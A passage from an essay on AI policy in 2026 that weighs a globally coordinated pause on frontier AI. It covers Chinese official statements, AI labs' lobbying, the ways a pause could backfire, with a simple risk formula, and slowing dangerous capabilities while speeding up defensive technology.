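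Official Chinese statements give some reason to test Bessent's claim that China won't pause. In November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

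A government can fear AI and still want to lead in it, and an essay isn't an offer to stop developing it. But American negotiators would have to ask China to find out what it would accept. The two governments have taken a small step towards talking. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### The lobbying test

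In 2025 a sceptic on an internet forum doubted that competition was making AI companies go much faster than they would jointly choose. The sceptic argued that the companies already have a reason to be careful, because they bear much of the risk themselves. If they wanted collective restraint, the sceptic added, they would lobby for measures to slow everybody down, even as they kept moving as fast as they could, but the sceptic knew of no such lobbying.

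On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the July petition, and Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside audits and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. This went well beyond the transparency laws and chip export controls that Anthropic had mainly supported before. Amodei had already called those measures insufficient in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026).

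But Alex Bores, one of the state legislators who called for a pacing framework, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Without outside audits, nobody could verify compliance with the limits that Brockman and Altman later proposed.

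Anthropic therefore nearly meets the test, while OpenAI meets it in its public statements but not in all of its lobbying. Neither has asked for a general halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants only to slow it.

Self-interest might explain even this much support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. A leader may benefit from rules that preserve everyone's position, and Amodei promises that developers would get more time without losing their commercial advantage. Chip export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal too, and Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic. A company that is behind could hope to catch up during a slowdown, so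 self-interest can explain support from almost anyone.

The sceptic's test is therefore weaker than it looks, because companies might lobby for restraint out of fear, greed or both. Support for a rule that hurt the company before its rivals would be better evidence of fear. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competitors useful information by publishing their loss figures, which is some evidence of it. The evidence would be much stronger if either backed a binding limit that its own best unreleased model already exceeded.

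### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve bad timing, work moving elsewhere, excessive enforcement or a halt that never ends.

A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. People may also stop listening to campaigners who keep predicting disasters that don't come. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The best safeguard is to prepare for a pause early but start it late, as the petition's signatories want. But preparation can't remove the economic cost. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on enthusiasm for AI,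 and Bostrom fears that a recession would make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Work could also move to secret laboratories or less careful countries. A pause that exempted national security could shift work to the military, where the public would know less about it. Suppose a pause lowered the careful developers' launch risk from 20% to 15% but created a chance that a secret project with a launch risk of 50% would finish first. The pause would increase the overall risk if that chance were above one in seven. Chip tracking and inspections with no military exemption would lower the chance. A short pause would also lower it, because a secret project that starts far behind needs time to catch up. False accusations of cheating could start a conflict, so governments would also need a trusted way to investigate accusations.

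Bostrom worries that a global system strong enough to stop AI research might push the world towards totalitarian rule. Inspectors can limit this danger by focusing on large data centres, which few people own, and leaving home computers and ordinary research alone. This is a reason to prefer a high cap and a short pause. As smaller computers became powerful enough to build dangerous systems, a long ban would need either more surveillance or more tolerance of cheating. But under a weak agency, companies might spend their time filling in forms that do nothing for safety.

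Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who decides to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. People could likewise postpone the launch a little each time the date arrived. If successive leaders were all healthy and had decades left to live, each new group might have its own reasons for delay.

How much this matters depends on how much safety the pause buys. Let p be the launch risk without a pause, p′ the risk after it, and π the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Even if never building strong AI were as bad as a failed launch, the pause would improve the odds as long as

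π < (p − p′) / (1 − p′)

If a year's pause lowered the launch risk only from 20% to 19%, a 1.2% chance that the pause became permanent would cancel the benefit. If the pause came late and cut the risk to 10.5%, as in Bostrom's example of a 16-month pause after developers have built the system, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of it becoming permanent was below about 11%. People who would be fairly content in a world without strong AI could accept a higher chance.

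A pause would be less likely to become permanent if it had an expiry date, especially if governments had to vote to extend it and had agreed beforehand what evidence would end it. But if development resumed automatically, it might do so before the safeguards were ready. Bostrom thinks a pause brought about by technical experts is less likely to last forever than one driven by a mass movement against AI. But an expert-led pause would have less public support, and a government under commercial pressure might abandon it too soon.

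### Slowing some things and speeding up others

Under an agreement, governments and companies could slow the development of the most dangerous abilities, such as AI that improves itself without human oversight, while speeding up technology that protects people. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to AI. Medical research could continue, which would reduce the number of lives lost to delay.

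In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The same skill can help a company repair its software or help a criminal attack it. Brockman speaks of a "defenders window", which OpenAI explains as the limited period when defenders can use the most advanced AI before similar models become widely available. If Epoch AI is right about how far downloadable models lag behind the most advanced ones, defenders have six or seven months. Banks might manage most of their repairs in that time, but many hospitals run old equipment that they can't easily update or replace. Slowing frontier development would help these hospitals only if it also delayed the models that attackers can download.

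Defenders are in a weaker position in biology than in software, because vaccines take longer to make than software repairs. Developers would have to restrict a model's ability to help design pathogens rather than quickly release that ability to everyone. Disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and spare vaccine capacity also help against natural outbreaks, and governments can pay for them without waiting for better AI.

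Alignment research is the hardest case. Developers want to speed it up with AI agents, and one commenter on the petition was "shocked" by how much agents had already helped the best researchers. But an agent that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments that make AI more capable. A company could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety, and embedded evaluators could check that it did so, though they would sometimes have to judge whether an experiment served safety or capabilities. Tools for verifying how chips are used raise fewer such doubts because they do little to make AI more capable, and every agreement that limits computing power would need them.
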